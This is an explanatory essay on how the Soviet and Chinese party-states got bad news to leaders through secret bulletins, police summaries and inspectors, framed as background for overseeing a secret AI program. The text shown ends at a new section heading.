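# Internal reporting and inspection in the Soviet Union and China, and whether it could oversee a secret AI program

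## Why one-party states build secret channels for bad news

The Soviet Union (1922–1991) and the People's Republic of China (founded in 1949) are the largest states that a single communist party has ruled. Neither has allowed an independent press, except the Soviet Union in its last few years. In a country with free newspapers, a prime minister may read about a cracked dam or a failed harvest before the responsible ministry reports it. Rulers who forbid such newspapers still want this information, so both states built substitutes: secret news bulletins, party inspectors, security officers inside research institutes, military officers who checked weapons at the factory, party committees in workplaces and official panels of scientists.

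Each of these is an internal channel, meaning any route by which bad news reaches leaders without becoming public. Outside scrutiny comes from people whom the examined body does not control and who can publish what they find. Most government work in most countries gets some of both. A secret state program has only internal channels, and if the program is dangerous, as a secret effort to build advanced AI might be, much depends on how well those channels work.

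### Party and state, side by side

The Congressional Research Service, which does research for the US Congress, calls China a Leninist "party-state" in its *China Primer* (2026), meaning that the Communist Party makes decisions and the government carries them out. The party and the government have parallel hierarchies from Beijing down to the small towns, and at every level the party leader outranks its government counterpart. A provincial party secretary, for example, outranks the governor. The party's top bodies are a Central Committee of 205 members, a Politburo of 23 and a Politburo Standing Committee of seven, which makes the most important decisions.

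The same people often hold posts in both the party and state hierarchies. A provincial governor is always also a deputy secretary of the provincial party committee, according to *China's Political System in Charts* (Congressional Research Service, 2021). Ministries and other state bodies each contain a "leading party members group", which answers to the party committee at the same level. The group's head is the institution's party secretary. Some ministries also report to a party department. The Ministry of Culture, for instance, reports to the one in charge of propaganda.

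The party also reaches into the workplace. Article 30 of its constitution requires a party organization in any enterprise, school, hospital, research institute or army company with three or more party members (English text in China Daily, 2023). At the end of 2025, the party had 101.29 million members in 5.43 million of these primary-level organizations (Xinhua, *CPC membership grows to over 101 million*, 2026), an average of about 19 members each.

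China took this design from the Soviet Union, where party committees shadowed the government from Moscow through the republics, provinces and districts to individual factories. Article 6 of the Soviet constitution reserved political leadership for the party until Soviet leaders amended it in 1990. The Chinese party's main newspaper has since blamed that amendment for the Soviet collapse.

A Politburo of 23 people cannot look into 5.43 million workplaces. It learns about the provinces from provincial committees, which learn about the counties from county committees, and each level condenses what it receives before sending it on. The party's written rules provide many ways to report bad news internally but forbid publishing it. Lower organizations must report on their work and ask for instructions, and higher ones must listen to them regularly. Any member may take a complaint as far as the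 Central Committee and ask for a reply. A lower body that thinks an order is wrong may ask its superiors to change it and, if they refuse, appeal one level further up. In the meantime, it must carry out the order and keep its disagreement private.

Officials have reason to hide failures because the person who reads their reports usually has a say in their next job. The party's Organization Department assigns people to posts across the whole system, and even when members of a workplace elect their own secretary, the level above has to approve the result. The official who receives a report of a failure has a superior too, and must decide whether to forward something that will count against the whole province or ministry. Officials who conceal a failure risk being punished later if their superiors find out, but an honest report is certain to cause embarrassment right away.

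### The dictator's dilemma

The economist Ronald Wintrobe named the general problem in *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998), a chapter of his book on the political economy of dictatorship. The more subordinates fear a ruler, the less the ruler can trust what they report. Wintrobe's example is the emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities kept sending him every prize they had, and he concluded that only the Greeks really understood music. He could not tell admiration from obedience, and more power would not have helped him, because his power was the reason their praise was unreliable.

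Wintrobe went on to argue that a more powerful dictator therefore has more reason to be afraid. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, tested that step with a simple mathematical model. In it a ruler is popular with some prior probability *p*. If he is popular, the public always shows support. If he is unpopular, the public shows support anyway with probability *q*, and *q* rises with repression. A ruler who sees a cheering crowd should then believe that he is popular with probability

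*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

As an illustration, a ruler might have a prior chance of 0.4 of being popular. In a mild regime, where *q* is 0.1, a cheering crowd raises that chance to 0.87. In a harsh regime, where *q* is 0.9, it raises the chance only to 0.43, so the ruler learns almost nothing from the cheers.

Repression also makes the security forces easier to call out, which affects what the ruler does next. When repression is light, everyone believes the cheers, so the opposition stays at home and the ruler faces no dilemma. When it is very heavy, he calls out the forces every time, whether or not a threat exists, and survives. Repression in this model always reduces what the ruler knows, but it endangers him only between these extremes, and only if he was unlikely to be popular in the first place. He then gambles that his support is real, and sometimes he loses. Gehlbach and colleagues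 give the example of the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceauşescu, who stepped onto a balcony in December 1989 expecting applause, met jeers, and was dead within days.

The formula applies to laboratories as well as crowds. If a director would write "no serious problems" whether or not there were any, the minister has no reason to change his mind when he reads it. The remedy is harder to apply to a laboratory, because a ruler who is unsure of his popularity can put police on the streets just in case, while one who is unsure whether a reactor is sound would have to shut it down.

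Fear persists at the top of these systems. The Congressional Research Service noted that by March 2026, Xi Jinping's purge of senior commanders had left one uniformed officer actively serving under him on the commission that runs China's armed forces. The remaining generals have an obvious reason to be careful about what they tell him, though the purge does not prove that they tell him less.

### Shading the report without fear

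Subordinates can mislead a boss even when nobody threatens them. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast 1993) showed how this happens in an ordinary firm. In its model, as described in the Overcoming Bias post *Why Yes Men*, a boss needs to estimate a number, such as the best value for part of a design. An employee can learn more about it by working harder, but the boss cannot observe that effort. He therefore compares the employee's answer with his own rough estimate and pays more when the two are close.

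This does get the employee to work, since measuring the truth carefully helps predict what the boss will have found. But any hint about the boss's opinion helps too, and an employee who wants the bonus will use both. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that an engineer's tests point to a 10 percent chance of failure, but the engineer has picked up that the director believes it is 2 percent. If the engineer weights the two equally, the report will say 6 percent. The director does not know how much the engineer had guessed about his opinion, so he cannot work back to the 10 and may take the 6 as independent evidence that he was not far off.

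Prendergast concludes that the wish to conform comes from the employer's need to reward effort. A firm that values honesty may therefore do better to drop performance pay and accept less effort. Communist parties went about as far as possible in the other direction by letting superiors decide their subordinates' whole careers. Prendergast's model also predicts that decisions will become more centralized, since a boss who hears his own opinion repeated back to him has less reason to delegate.

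Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, objected from a free-market standpoint that yes-men are mainly a problem of government, because firms full of them lose money and go bankrupt while a ministry can carry on. Such firms can survive for years, but Block is right that feedback matters. Prendergast's model assumes that nobody will ever learn more about the number than the two estimates reveal. Where the truth comes out soon, as it does when a rocket is launched, a boss can reward accuracy instead of agreement. Rare disasters provide much less feedback. A plant with a 1 percent chance of a serious accident each year has about a 90 percent chance of getting through a decade without one, and during that time the engineer who called it safe looks at least as good as the engineer who warned of the danger.

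### Four questions, and some arithmetic

An internal channel can fail at several points, and a channel that is strong at one of them may be useless at another. Four questions separate them:

- Does it see the danger? An inspector who audits expense accounts will not notice a flawed reactor, however honest the inspector is.
- Can the reporter speak safely? This is where Wintrobe's and Prendergast's arguments apply.
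- Does the report reach the top unaltered? Every office that summarizes a warning has a chance to soften it, delay it or drop it.
- Does anyone act? Leaders may receive a warning and ignore it, or punish the sender. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* sets out a theory of autocracies in which better-informed subordinates have no chance of stopping a ruinous decision, and counts Mao's Great Leap Forward, which ended in famine, among its cases.

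Most bad news can fail to reach the leadership even when no official is especially dishonest. If five levels of officials stand between a workshop and the leadership, and each independently passes on bad news with probability 0.8, the news reaches the top with probability 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.33. For nine warnings in ten to get through, each official would have to forward about 98 in every 100. These numbers are illustrative. Real officials also do not decide independently, since all five may withhold a warning about the leader's favorite project or hurry to forward one about a rival's.

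By the same figures, silence should reassure leaders only a little. If they initially think a project has a 10 percent chance of a serious hidden fault and hear nothing through this chain, they should lower their estimate only to about 7 percent.

One remedy is to build more than one chain. Two separate chains of this quality would deliver the warning with probability 0.55, and three with probability 0.70. Another is to shorten the chain by sending someone from the capital to look. Soviet and Chinese leaders did both, which helps explain why their systems had so many overlapping inspectorates, bulletins and police reports. The gain depends on the chains being separate, because three chains that the same party secretary can pressure are no better than one.

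### The case that communist rulers were well informed

Martin Dimitrov, a political scientist at Tulane University, thinks the pessimists have the history wrong. In *Dictatorship and information* (2023), he starts from the observation that single-party communist regimes have on average outlasted every other kind of dictatorship, which would be surprising if their rulers were poorly informed. He argues that these regimes came close to solving the dictator's dilemma, and in some cases did solve it, through three channels: the party itself, the security police, and classified journalism written only for officials. The channels deliberately overlapped so that leaders could compare several accounts of the same event.

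The evidence comes mostly from archival documents. In an interview with Christopher Marquis, *Martin Dimitrov on 'Dictatorship and Information'* (2023), Dimitrov said he had worked in 30 archival collections in China, Russia, Bulgaria, Germany, Taiwan, the United States, Cuba and Argentina. He also conducted about a hundred interviews and read about a hundred memoirs, but he gives them little weight because few of the people he met knew the whole system, and memoir writers forget or invent things. He prefers documents that officials wrote for other officials without expecting outsiders to read them. He told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in March 2023 that he looks at who received each document, how it circulated and what leaders wrote in the margins.

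The officials in these files seem fairly shrewd. A former employee of a Bulgarian polling center told Dimitrov that when surveys found 90 to 92 percent agreement with official policy, the staff told their superiors it could not be true, and the superiors already knew. CACR's interview *Martin K. Dimitrov on China's Regime Resilience in Comparative Perspective* (2023) includes this story and also covers why officials valued complaints. People who write to the authorities about housing or unpaid wages have no reason to lie about what they want. Officials in both Bulgaria and China took a fall in the number of letters as a bad sign, because it suggested that citizens had stopped expecting help and might protest in the streets instead.

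On Dimitrov's account, the East European regimes that fell in 1989 knew their rule was under threat. Bulgaria's leader, Todor Zhivkov, lost power even though he knew about the public's discontent and the plot against him in his own Politburo, as Matovski (2024) stressed in a review of Dimitrov's book. Security-service reports of growing unrest had emboldened the plotters, so information meant to protect Zhivkov sped up his fall. Dimitrov argues that by the late 1980s Bulgaria lacked the two things a regime needs to use what it knows: economic growth to pay for concessions, and enough public fear for a few selective arrests to work.

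This is a serious challenge to the idea that such rulers are poorly informed, and Ceauşescu's surprise on his balcony does not refute it, since Romania's leader may have been poorly informed while neighboring Bulgaria's leaders were not. The argument from long survival is weaker, because regimes can last for many reasons besides good information. Archives are also biased. They preserve the warnings that somebody wrote down but not those that frightened officials kept to themselves, so they are better evidence of what leaders knew than of what they missed. Dimitrov acknowledges that all documents have biases, and he found one large gap himself. Bulgaria and China both recruited too few informants among their ethnic minorities and received few complaints from them.

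For anyone interested in dangerous technology, the larger limit is that Dimitrov set out to study how rulers learn about popular discontent, not technical hazards. Millions of people know when their wages are late, and they gain by saying so, but a flaw in a secret weapon or machine may be known to only a dozen specialists, who will probably be blamed if they report it. The policeman, the party secretary and the journalist can each observe unrest in a town for themselves, but inside a closed institute they may all have to ask the same dozen people.

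## China's classified news reports for officials

Reporters at Xinhua, China's state news agency, write some stories for the public and others for secret bulletins that only officials may read. The secret reports, which officials call *neican*, or "internal reference", cover strikes, accidents, corruption and anger at the party. These subjects would be ordinary news in many countries, but Chinese editors often consider them unfit to print.

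Dake Kang's 2022 Associated Press investigation, *In Xi's China, even internal reports fall prey to censorship*, found that newspapers, think tanks and universities across the country have such channels. Most serve local and provincial officials, on matters as minor as the disposal of spoiled pickles in Hunan. Xinhua and the party newspaper *People's Daily* are among the few institutions that write directly for the national leadership.

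### The path of one report

In the late 1990s, Xinhua reporter Gao Qinrong overheard train passengers complaining about an irrigation scheme in Yuncheng, a drought-stricken prefecture in Shanxi province. Party leaders there had spent 200 million yuan on it. Gao went to Yuncheng and gathered interviews and hundreds of photographs, according to the South China Morning Post's *Corruption in the pipeline*. A local newspaper had reported 67,000 new water tanks in six months. Gao found that the tanks had no water source and no pipes to the fields.

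Editors decide where such a story goes. The same people write for the public and the internal press, as Dimitrov (2025), in *Eyes Only*, explains, and the editors at each outlet choose between the two. If they choose the internal press, they also have to pick a bulletin, which depends on how sensitive the story is and how senior its readers should be. China has four grades of restriction (internal, confidential, secret and top secret), and the circle of recipients shrinks with each. Top-secret material generally goes only to Politburo members and provincial party secretaries. Xinhua alone has four tiers of bulletin, according to Chinese press accounts from the 2010s:

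| Bulletin | Main readers | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic Dynamics Proof, Attachment | Politburo Standing Committee and officials directly concerned | The most important and urgent matters |
| Domestic Dynamics Proof, and Reference Proof for foreign news | Leaders of provinces and ministries, and their deputies | Important developments, sensitive issues and recommendations |
| Internal Reference | Officials at the level of prefectures and departments | Less sensitive reports |
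| Internal Reference Selection | County officials and regimental officers | A weekly selection of the least sensitive items |

Gao's own agency did not run his article. The internal edition of *People's Daily* printed it on May 27, 1998, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *China* (2000), an open letter to the country's president. Because there was more than one bulletin, a story that one set of editors turned down could still reach officials through another.

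A leader who receives a report can ignore it, read it, or read it and write an instruction on it, called a *pishi*. Dimitrov notes that under the bureaucracy's internal rules, a report with a *pishi* automatically becomes a policy document, so the responsible ministry or province can no longer treat it as mere news. The party's General Office has a large staff to handle these reports and instructions for the leaders. *Reshaping the State* (Tsai 2026) describes the office as the party's core secretarial organization, which gathers and processes information for the leaders and responds to their instructions.

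No instruction on Gao's report has come to light. The Central Commission for Discipline Inspection (CCDI), the party's body for investigating its own members, also received the report and sent a local team to see him in April 1998. According to his wife, the team questioned him about his sources and motives. By that fall, the Guangzhou newspaper *Southern Weekend* and state television had both picked up the story, but nobody held the officials in Yuncheng to account. Police arrested Gao that December on charges that came to include bribery, embezzlement and pimping. After a one-day closed trial, a court sentenced him to 13 years, of which he served eight. After his release, the government refused him a passport to collect a press award abroad.

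Gao's report reached its intended readers, but that did not protect him from the people it exposed. He was arrested after the story became public, so the newspapers and television may have done more to provoke the arrest than the bulletin did. Either way, other reporters in Shanxi would have learned that this kind of reporting could get them arrested.

### The rules of 1953

For decades, outsiders knew very little about these bulletins. Schoenhals (1985), in *Elite Information in China*, pieced together a picture of the main one, *Neibu Cankao* (the Internal Reference of the table), from collections of party documents and talks with Chinese informants. By then it appeared twice a day. Its charter was a set of regulations that the party's Central Committee had issued in July 1953, which named six topics:

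1. How local authorities carry out party policy, and especially their difficulties and errors.
2. The political mood of different social groups, the hardships they face and their opinion of the authorities.
3. Problems in "united front" work, meaning the party's relations with groups outside it.
4. Party experiments that are too new and untested to report openly.
5. Natural disasters and "counterrevolutionary" activity.
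6. Any other important matter that would be inappropriate to report in public.

The regulations made journalists "only responsible for the objective reporting of facts". They were not to give opinions or ask the authorities to do anything. In the late 1970s, for example, a Xinhua dispatch from the northwestern region of Ningxia reported that up to a thousand people at a time had gathered to ask the gods for medicine, and that 28 trucks had brought people to one county on an October night to burn incense. The editors then blamed the revival of these practices on a shortage of doctors and clinics, so the rule evidently left some room for explanation.

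A ban on opinions makes it harder for reporters to promote a policy under cover of news. It also lets them describe a failure without appearing to instruct the Central Committee. But it works less well for dangers that leaders can't judge from the facts alone. A leader who reads about a flood or a riot can see what response is needed, but a report of a few odd pneumonia cases or a strange reading during a reactor test means little to him unless someone explains how bad it could get.

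The regulations also covered reports that criticized the local party. Xinhua's reporters answered to the head office in Beijing, but the party committees where they worked also supervised them. Reporters could send reports on committees below the prefectural level straight to the head office. They had to show reports on problems in a provincial or municipal committee to a responsible person on that committee first. If the committee disagreed, the reporter could still send the article, with the committee's view attached. This was fairer than a veto, but it meant that a provincial leader knew the reporter's findings and identity before Beijing did.

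Schoenhals thought the bulletin was almost more important as a check on lower officials than for the information in it. Xinhua's reporters covered errors only up to a certain level. By the mid-1980s, a separate and equally secretive bulletin, written by journalists working with the party's discipline inspectors, covered errors at higher levels.

Schoenhals counted back from two dated issues and guessed that *Neibu Cankao* began in 1951, but Dimitrov has since worked with issues from September 1949. Schoenhals put its readership at 1,000 to 2,000 and called it the most exclusive publication of its kind in China. It now ranks third among Xinhua's four tiers, below more restricted bulletins. The ban on opinions has loosened, at least outside Xinhua. The *People's Daily* bulletin already carried its journalists' comments in 1979, and scholars now use internal reports to recommend policies. Under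 a leaked directive from 2011, internal reports should still be written in objective and clear prose.

### What the reports have achieved

A library in Hong Kong holds every issue of *Neibu Cankao* from 1949 to 1964, so historians can check what leaders received in those years. Dimitrov analyzed all 3,612 issues up to December 1964. They covered episodes of famine, shortages, theft, corruption and unrest among ethnic minorities, but their most frequent subject was hostile opinion about the party and its policies. None of this appeared in *People's Daily*. In 1953 Mao Zedong praised Xinhua for its coverage of abuses by rural officials, which he said gave the Central Committee a good idea of how its instructions were working out.

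The Associated Press credits these reports with toppling officials, changing policies and launching campaigns against poverty and waste. One Xinhua journalist's internal reports helped bring down a senior executive of a state company. In 2022, a foreign affairs expert suggested in an internal report that China's foreign minister call his Ukrainian counterpart. The call took place about a week later, and colleagues congratulated the expert in a group chat. The timing suggests the report prompted the call, although the foreign ministry may have been planning it anyway.

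An older case is better documented. In December 1959, *Neibu Cankao* printed a Xinhua report on pig breeding at a commune in Hebei, together with a letter from Mao, who wanted party leaders at every level to consider expanding pig breeding on a grand scale. Mao had used a single local report to advise the whole leadership. However, the report was positive, even though China was in the middle of a famine.

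The best figures on leaders' attention come from Xinhua's yearbooks. In 2005, central leaders wrote instructions on 1,460 of the agency's internal reports, an average of four a day. In 2011 they did so on 4,557, or more than 12 a day, and Dimitrov writes that their attention has grown further since. These numbers are strong evidence that communist leaders don't ignore what their informants send them, despite the old complaint that they do. They are much weaker evidence of candor, because a leader can write an instruction on a flattering report as easily as on an alarming one. Mao's letter about the pigs, for example, began by calling the report "very good".

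Chinese academics told Dimitrov that an internal report can bring a bigger bonus or a faster promotion than an article in an open journal. These rewards get more people to write for the leadership, but they also give them a reason to write what the leadership will like, which is the problem with performance pay that Prendergast described.

### Lobbying, pressure and gold

Because the leaders relied on the bulletins, people tried to control what was in them. In 1962, Mao rebuked Xinhua for printing too many favorable reports on "responsibility systems", experiments that gave farming households more control over their work, and banned further ones. Schoenhals believed, on scant evidence, that Mao feared the reports would win over a majority of his colleagues. The party adopted a similar system nationwide in the early 1980s, after Mao's death, so he seems to have cut off a source of good information.

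Mao also complained that the bulletins exaggerated. In 1959 he told provincial leaders that reports of unrest at Beijing University two years earlier had frightened him more than they should have, and he suggested that the Anti-Rightist Campaign, a harsh purge of the party's critics, was partly based on that error. He had an obvious interest in blaming his sources, but the incentive he described is real, because reporters whom the party asks to look for enemies will tend to find them.

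Local officials know that these reporters can advance or ruin their careers. Alfred Wu, a former reporter who met Xi Jinping when Xi was governor of Fujian, told the Associated Press that Xi was always socializing with journalists from the outlets that could report directly to Beijing. Other officials have used threats and intimidation to keep bad news from their superiors. China Digital Times noted an unusual case in which media in Fujian publicly attacked a report in Xinhua's internal bulletin. The bulletins are state secrets, so someone must have disclosed the report's contents to people in the province.

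Other officials paid journalists not to report. In June 2002, an explosion at a gold mine in Fanshi county, Shanxi, killed 38 miners. *Competition*, a South China Morning Post account from the following year, describes the cover-up. The mine's operators claimed that two men had died and four were injured, and coached ten miners who had been off that day to pose as survivors. Official investigators believed them. Four Xinhua reporters based in the provincial capital heard about the accident, but they went to the county government for confirmation instead of going to the mine. Officials there gave them food and drink, and the county magistrate used public money to give them 40,000 yuan in cash and 9,600 yuan's worth of gold ingots. Seven journalists from Shanxi publications also took bribes. Government agents waited at train and bus stations to pay arriving reporters to turn back.

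Two other newspapers, *Huashang News* from neighboring Shaanxi province and the national *China Youth Daily*, broke the story. Their reporters went to the mining town and revealed the real death toll and that the operators had moved, burned and buried the bodies. Xinhua then investigated its own staff and published the results in September 2003, as China Daily reported in *Journalists need ethical check-up* (2003).

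The Associated Press treats this case as corruption of the internal reporting system, while the earlier accounts mostly discuss news coverage. One bribe could buy both, because the same four reporters would have written the public story and the secret report. The official investigation had also failed, so both internal channels had produced the same false account. Correcting the record took something close to outside scrutiny, which was possible even in China because one province's officials had no power over another province's newspaper.

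### Liao Jun's two stories from Wuhan

When a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, the Xinhua reporter Liao Jun assured the public that the disease did not spread from person to person. But in a confidential report, she alerted senior officials to a mysterious and dangerous illness. Reporters in this system are expected to send alarming facts to officials while keeping the public calm.

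Liao's confidential report drew on leaked notices from the Wuhan health authorities that had appeared online, not on the automatic alert system that China had built for its hospitals. She also reported publicly that the authorities had detained eight "rumormongers" for spreading false information. The eight were doctors who had warned each other about the virus in online chats. According to the Associated Press, this story discouraged other people from speaking up and left the central leadership unaware of the virus's spread. The story therefore damaged Liao's own confidential reporting, because frightened doctors are poor sources for later internal reports.

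Dali Yang, a University of Chicago expert on Chinese politics, adds that Liao's internal reports lulled officials into thinking the outbreak was under control. The reports are still classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether her warning was too mild or its readers were too slow to act. The damage done by the story about the eight doctors is easier to establish because anyone in Wuhan could read it.

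### Have the reports become more timid under Xi?

The main evidence that the reports have become more cautious is the Associated Press investigation, which drew on interviews with a dozen Chinese academics, businesspeople and state journalists, several of whom spoke anonymously for fear of retribution. They said Xi's crackdown on dissent and the spread of electronic surveillance had made people more careful, even in confidential reports. According to a close associate, the Xinhua journalist who had helped bring down the state-company executive could no longer publish such findings because the agency had stopped protecting him.

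Two cases from the war in Ukraine show where people thought the limits of internal reporting were. After the proposal for a call between foreign ministers succeeded, a colleague urged the same expert to recommend that Xi himself call Ukraine's president. The expert replied that anyone who recommended that would never be able to write another report. Hu Wei, a government adviser who opposed Beijing's closeness to Russia, published an essay online in March 2022 instead of submitting an internal report because he worried that his bosses would not approve one, according to Zhao Tong of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. More than 100,000 people viewed the essay, and censors blocked it within hours.

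A more recent case suggests that Xinhua's staff still have reason to be careful. In December 2024, the agency told a journalist named Gu that it would cancel his retirement benefits, according to a leaked document described in Radio Free Asia's *China punishes Xinhua journalist who called for probe into Li Keqiang’s death* (2025). Li was premier until 2023. The case concerns a political demand rather than an internal report, but Xinhua also employs the people who write for the bulletins.

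Other evidence suggests that the system still works. Xi has called internal reports "very important" and said he has paid attention to them throughout his career. The journalist's associate, despite his complaints, told the Associated Press that the system was still powerful and active. *How China's leaders stay in touch with reality*, a South China Morning Post column from late 2021, argued that the system exists to give leaders the unvarnished truth. Dimitrov makes this case most carefully. He points to bulletins that leaked in 2014 from Jiujiang, a prefecture in southeastern China, and concludes that internal publications still bring leaders news of popular discontent.

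Neither side has a large sample of the bulletins that leaders read today. Dimitrov's complete run stops in 1964, and his yearly figures for leaders' instructions stop in 2011, the year before Xi took power. The Associated Press's dozen interviews are also a small sample, and people who agree to talk to a foreign news agency may be unusually frustrated. The two accounts are fairly consistent if the reports have become more numerous while covering a narrower range of subjects. Dimitrov's examples from the Xi years are mostly about public opinion, which the leadership wants to know about, while the worst examples in the Associated Press report concern decisions that Xi has already made.

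Censorship can distort even the reports on public opinion. Xinhua's monitoring system covers more than 700 print publications, 300 major websites and 300 discussion forums. In one week of October 2014 it found 1,576 items about Jiujiang, which analysts can sort into positive, neutral and negative. But the party also employs huge numbers of censors to remove posts from the same internet. If they delete the angriest complaints before anyone counts them, the bulletin will make the public look calmer than it is.

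The General Office can bypass some of these filters. According to Tsai, by 2017 it had more than 200 "reporting points" in local departments, companies and schools, whose informants could write to it without going through their superiors. By the ordinary route, the party office in Guangxi, a region of about 50 million people, may normally send only two items a day. Informants at the reporting points are still tempted to please the leaders, however, because the General Office rewards them when the leaders approve of what they have sent.

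Some limits predate Xi. In 2004, Hu Xingdou, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, said that military affairs and high-level corruption were off limits even in neican. A reporter could travel to Yuncheng and photograph a dry water tank, but he could not do the same at a weapons laboratory, and his editors would probably not have wanted the story.

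## Soviet closed bulletins, letter digests and police summaries

TASS, the Soviet state news agency, wrote secret bulletins for officials, as Xinhua does in China, but the TASS bulletins dealt mainly with events abroad. Soviet leaders relied on the security police, party officials and letters from citizens for news of trouble at home.

### White TASS and Red TASS

Russian rulers kept foreign news to themselves long before 1917. In the 17th century, the court of Tsar Alexei received handwritten extracts from foreign newspapers and did not let the public see them, according to Alexander Merkushev, an editor at TASS in the late 1980s. The extracts were so out of date that the court more than once addressed letters to heads of state who had died.

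The Soviet government founded TASS in 1925 to centralize its control over foreign news. According to Lenoe's *TASS*, the agency was supplying leaders with "Not for Press" bulletins by the late 1920s and probably did so for most of Soviet history. Two later bulletins became known as White TASS and Red TASS, and Red TASS went to fewer people.

Kniazkov, in *Hack in the USSR*, describes how TASS gathered this material in the 1980s, when he worked in its New York and Washington bureaus. At about 11 p.m., a correspondent picked up the next day's *Washington Post* outside the newspaper's offices, then faxed the most important articles to Moscow with a three- or four-page summary in Russian. Editors there removed quotations they considered anti-Soviet, and couriers took the bulletin to party headquarters, the foreign and defense ministries, the KGB (the security police) and dozens of other institutions.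 TASS staff did the same in London, Paris, Bonn and Tokyo.

Clippings went into one of two bulletins. "A" had the larger circulation, which included middle-level government offices, research institutes and the embassies of friendly communist countries, so editors kept out anything remotely critical of Soviet policy. The critical articles went into "AD", including almost everything by Henry Kissinger, Ronald Reagan's speeches about the "evil empire" and the work of Western scholars who criticized the Soviet leadership. This looks like the division between White and Red TASS under other names. Separating the articles this way meant that researchers at the institutes, who might have been able to judge whether a foreign critic was right, did not see the criticism.

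TASS (1945), a surviving bulletin issued on October 23, had a far smaller circulation. It is top secret, two short paragraphs long, and ends with a list of its eight numbered copies. The first went to Stalin, and three went to the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, and his deputies Andrei Vyshinsky and Vladimir Dekanozov. One went to the party secretary Georgy Malenkov, two went to Lavrenty Beria and Vsevolod Merkulov, who ran the security police, and TASS filed the eighth.

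In it, the agency's Paris correspondent reported that France's information minister had secretly told the France Presse news agency not to distribute foreign-policy news favorable to the Soviet Union. He added that troops had appeared around Paris, including part of a tank division at Fontainebleau. The secret order and unexplained troop movements resemble what a neican reporter might look into at home rather than newspaper clippings, so TASS evidently did some secret reporting of its own, at least in France.

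### Home news from abroad

Soviet leaders could learn about other countries from journalists whom Soviet officials did not control, such as those at the *Washington Post*. At home, the people who knew about a failure were often responsible for it. This suggests that the bulletins would have been good on foreign affairs and poor on domestic ones.

The surviving documents support this only in part, because some domestic news reached officials through foreign reporters. The Digital Archive's *Telegraph Agency of the Soviet Union (TASS)* describes five other bulletins from 1945 and 1953. Two are digests of foreign news, including American arguments about the atomic bomb. The other three reproduce foreign broadcasts about Soviet affairs. One, for Stalin and Malenkov only, covers what Voice of America said about the death of Lev Mekhlis, a senior Soviet official. The other two are transcripts of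 appeals made during the June 1953 uprising in East Germany, asking Soviet soldiers there to return to their barracks. By the end of the 1980s, AD also included interviews that Boris Yeltsin and Baltic leaders had given to the foreign press, so Soviet officials could learn what Soviet politicians thought from a classified digest of foreign newspapers.

The Chernobyl disaster showed how much TASS depended on foreign reporters. The reactor exploded early on Saturday, April 26, 1986. Merkushev recalled that TASS journalists learned something was wrong from Reuters and Associated Press stories about radiation in Scandinavia. When they asked their Kiev bureau, the nearest to the plant, the correspondents there confirmed the accident but not its scale, because Ukrainian officials would tell them very little. In Moscow, the specialists who might have known something were unavailable. It then took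 all of Monday to get permission from the top of the government to publish one paragraph.

The journalists' ignorance does not show that the Politburo was equally ignorant, because the leaders had other sources, including the KGB, which had warned of defects at the plant years earlier. But TASS had a bureau near the accident and still got its first news of it from abroad. Foreign reporters had that news only because the radiation had crossed a border. If a fault had stayed inside a closed laboratory, they would have had no such clue.

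### What the police and the party heard

Soviet leaders received many reports about their population. In 1913 the tsar's government employed 49 people to open mail, mostly from diplomats and suspected revolutionaries. By 1920 the Soviet government had about 10,000 people reading nearly all mail and compiling summaries with extracts, according to Holquist's *Information Is the Alpha and Omega of Our Work* (1997). The security police later took over this work and produced regular reviews of the public mood.

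The tsar's government had tried something similar during the First World War. In October 1915, the interior minister ordered provincial and district officials to report every month on the population's mood. They first replied that it was satisfactory, then reported every month until the revolution of February 1917 that nothing had changed.

Soviet reports were much more detailed. In the 1930s each party organization in a factory or office was supposed to have an informant who told the district party secretary how fellow workers felt, according to the Historical Association, a British society. Officials combined these accounts into summaries for the regional party secretaries and the local police chief. The police also wrote their own summaries. Kilin found in *Information Reports of District Departments of OGPU of the Ural Region* that those from the Urals in 1924 served both to analyze society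 and to account for the work of the police. The second purpose gave the compilers a reason to make the police look effective.

Rimmel (1999), in *Svodki and popular opinion in Stalinist Leningrad*, compared police and party summaries (*svodki*) and found that they had opposite biases. The police concentrated on hostile opinion, while party officials preferred to describe a supportive public with a few isolated malcontents. Rimmel therefore trusts the criticism in party summaries more than the praise, because the compilers did not want to find criticism and the praise reads just like the party newspaper.

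Even honest party workers could pass on bad information. After Leonid Nikolaev shot dead the Leningrad party leader, Sergei Kirov, on December 1, 1934, the authorities concealed for three weeks that Nikolaev had been a party member. Many people in the city guessed it, but party instructors reported the guess as an "unhealthy" rumor and tried to refute it. One insisted that such riff-raff could never have got into the party. The instructors knew only what they had read in the newspapers, so they recorded a true statement as false.

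In January 1935, after weeks of meetings calling for merciless punishment of Kirov's supposed enemies, a court sentenced the former party leader Grigory Zinoviev to ten years in prison. Workers who complained that the sentence was too light were also recorded as "negative". The summaries thus measured how far people were from that day's official line rather than how unhappy they were with the government.

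Holquist argues that the Soviet state gathered this information to reshape people's minds, not to find out what the public wanted. As evidence, he notes that by 1944 nearly 8 percent of the prisoners in Soviet labor camps were informants, although the state already held the prisoners and knew they were hostile. This gives his argument some support, but camp commanders also had a more ordinary reason to want informants, which was to learn about planned escapes and strikes.

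By the later decades, the party's own reports had become something of a ritual. In Soviet Estonia, officials held compulsory meetings at which workers endorsed the government's policy as wise, then reported the approval to their superiors. *On the Attitudes of Residents of the Estonian SSR* (Kaasik, 2022) found that the reports usually played down criticism with the phrase "there are also some shortcomings" and treated each shortcoming as an isolated case. The reports also listed workers' questions, such as why no shop had rubber boots.

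Historians know less about what the KGB was writing, because most of its reports on the mood in Estonia since the late 1950s are in Russian archives that Estonian researchers generally cannot enter. According to the Hoover Institution, the KGB reported two days after Mikhail Gorbachev became party leader in March 1985 that 1,376 people across the Soviet Union had written 9,092 anti-Soviet leaflets and anonymous letters in the previous year. The number of writers fell to 1,275 in 1985. These figures are a poor measure of how many of the country's roughly 280 million people were discontented, because hardly anyone would risk writing a leaflet.

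### Letters to Moscow

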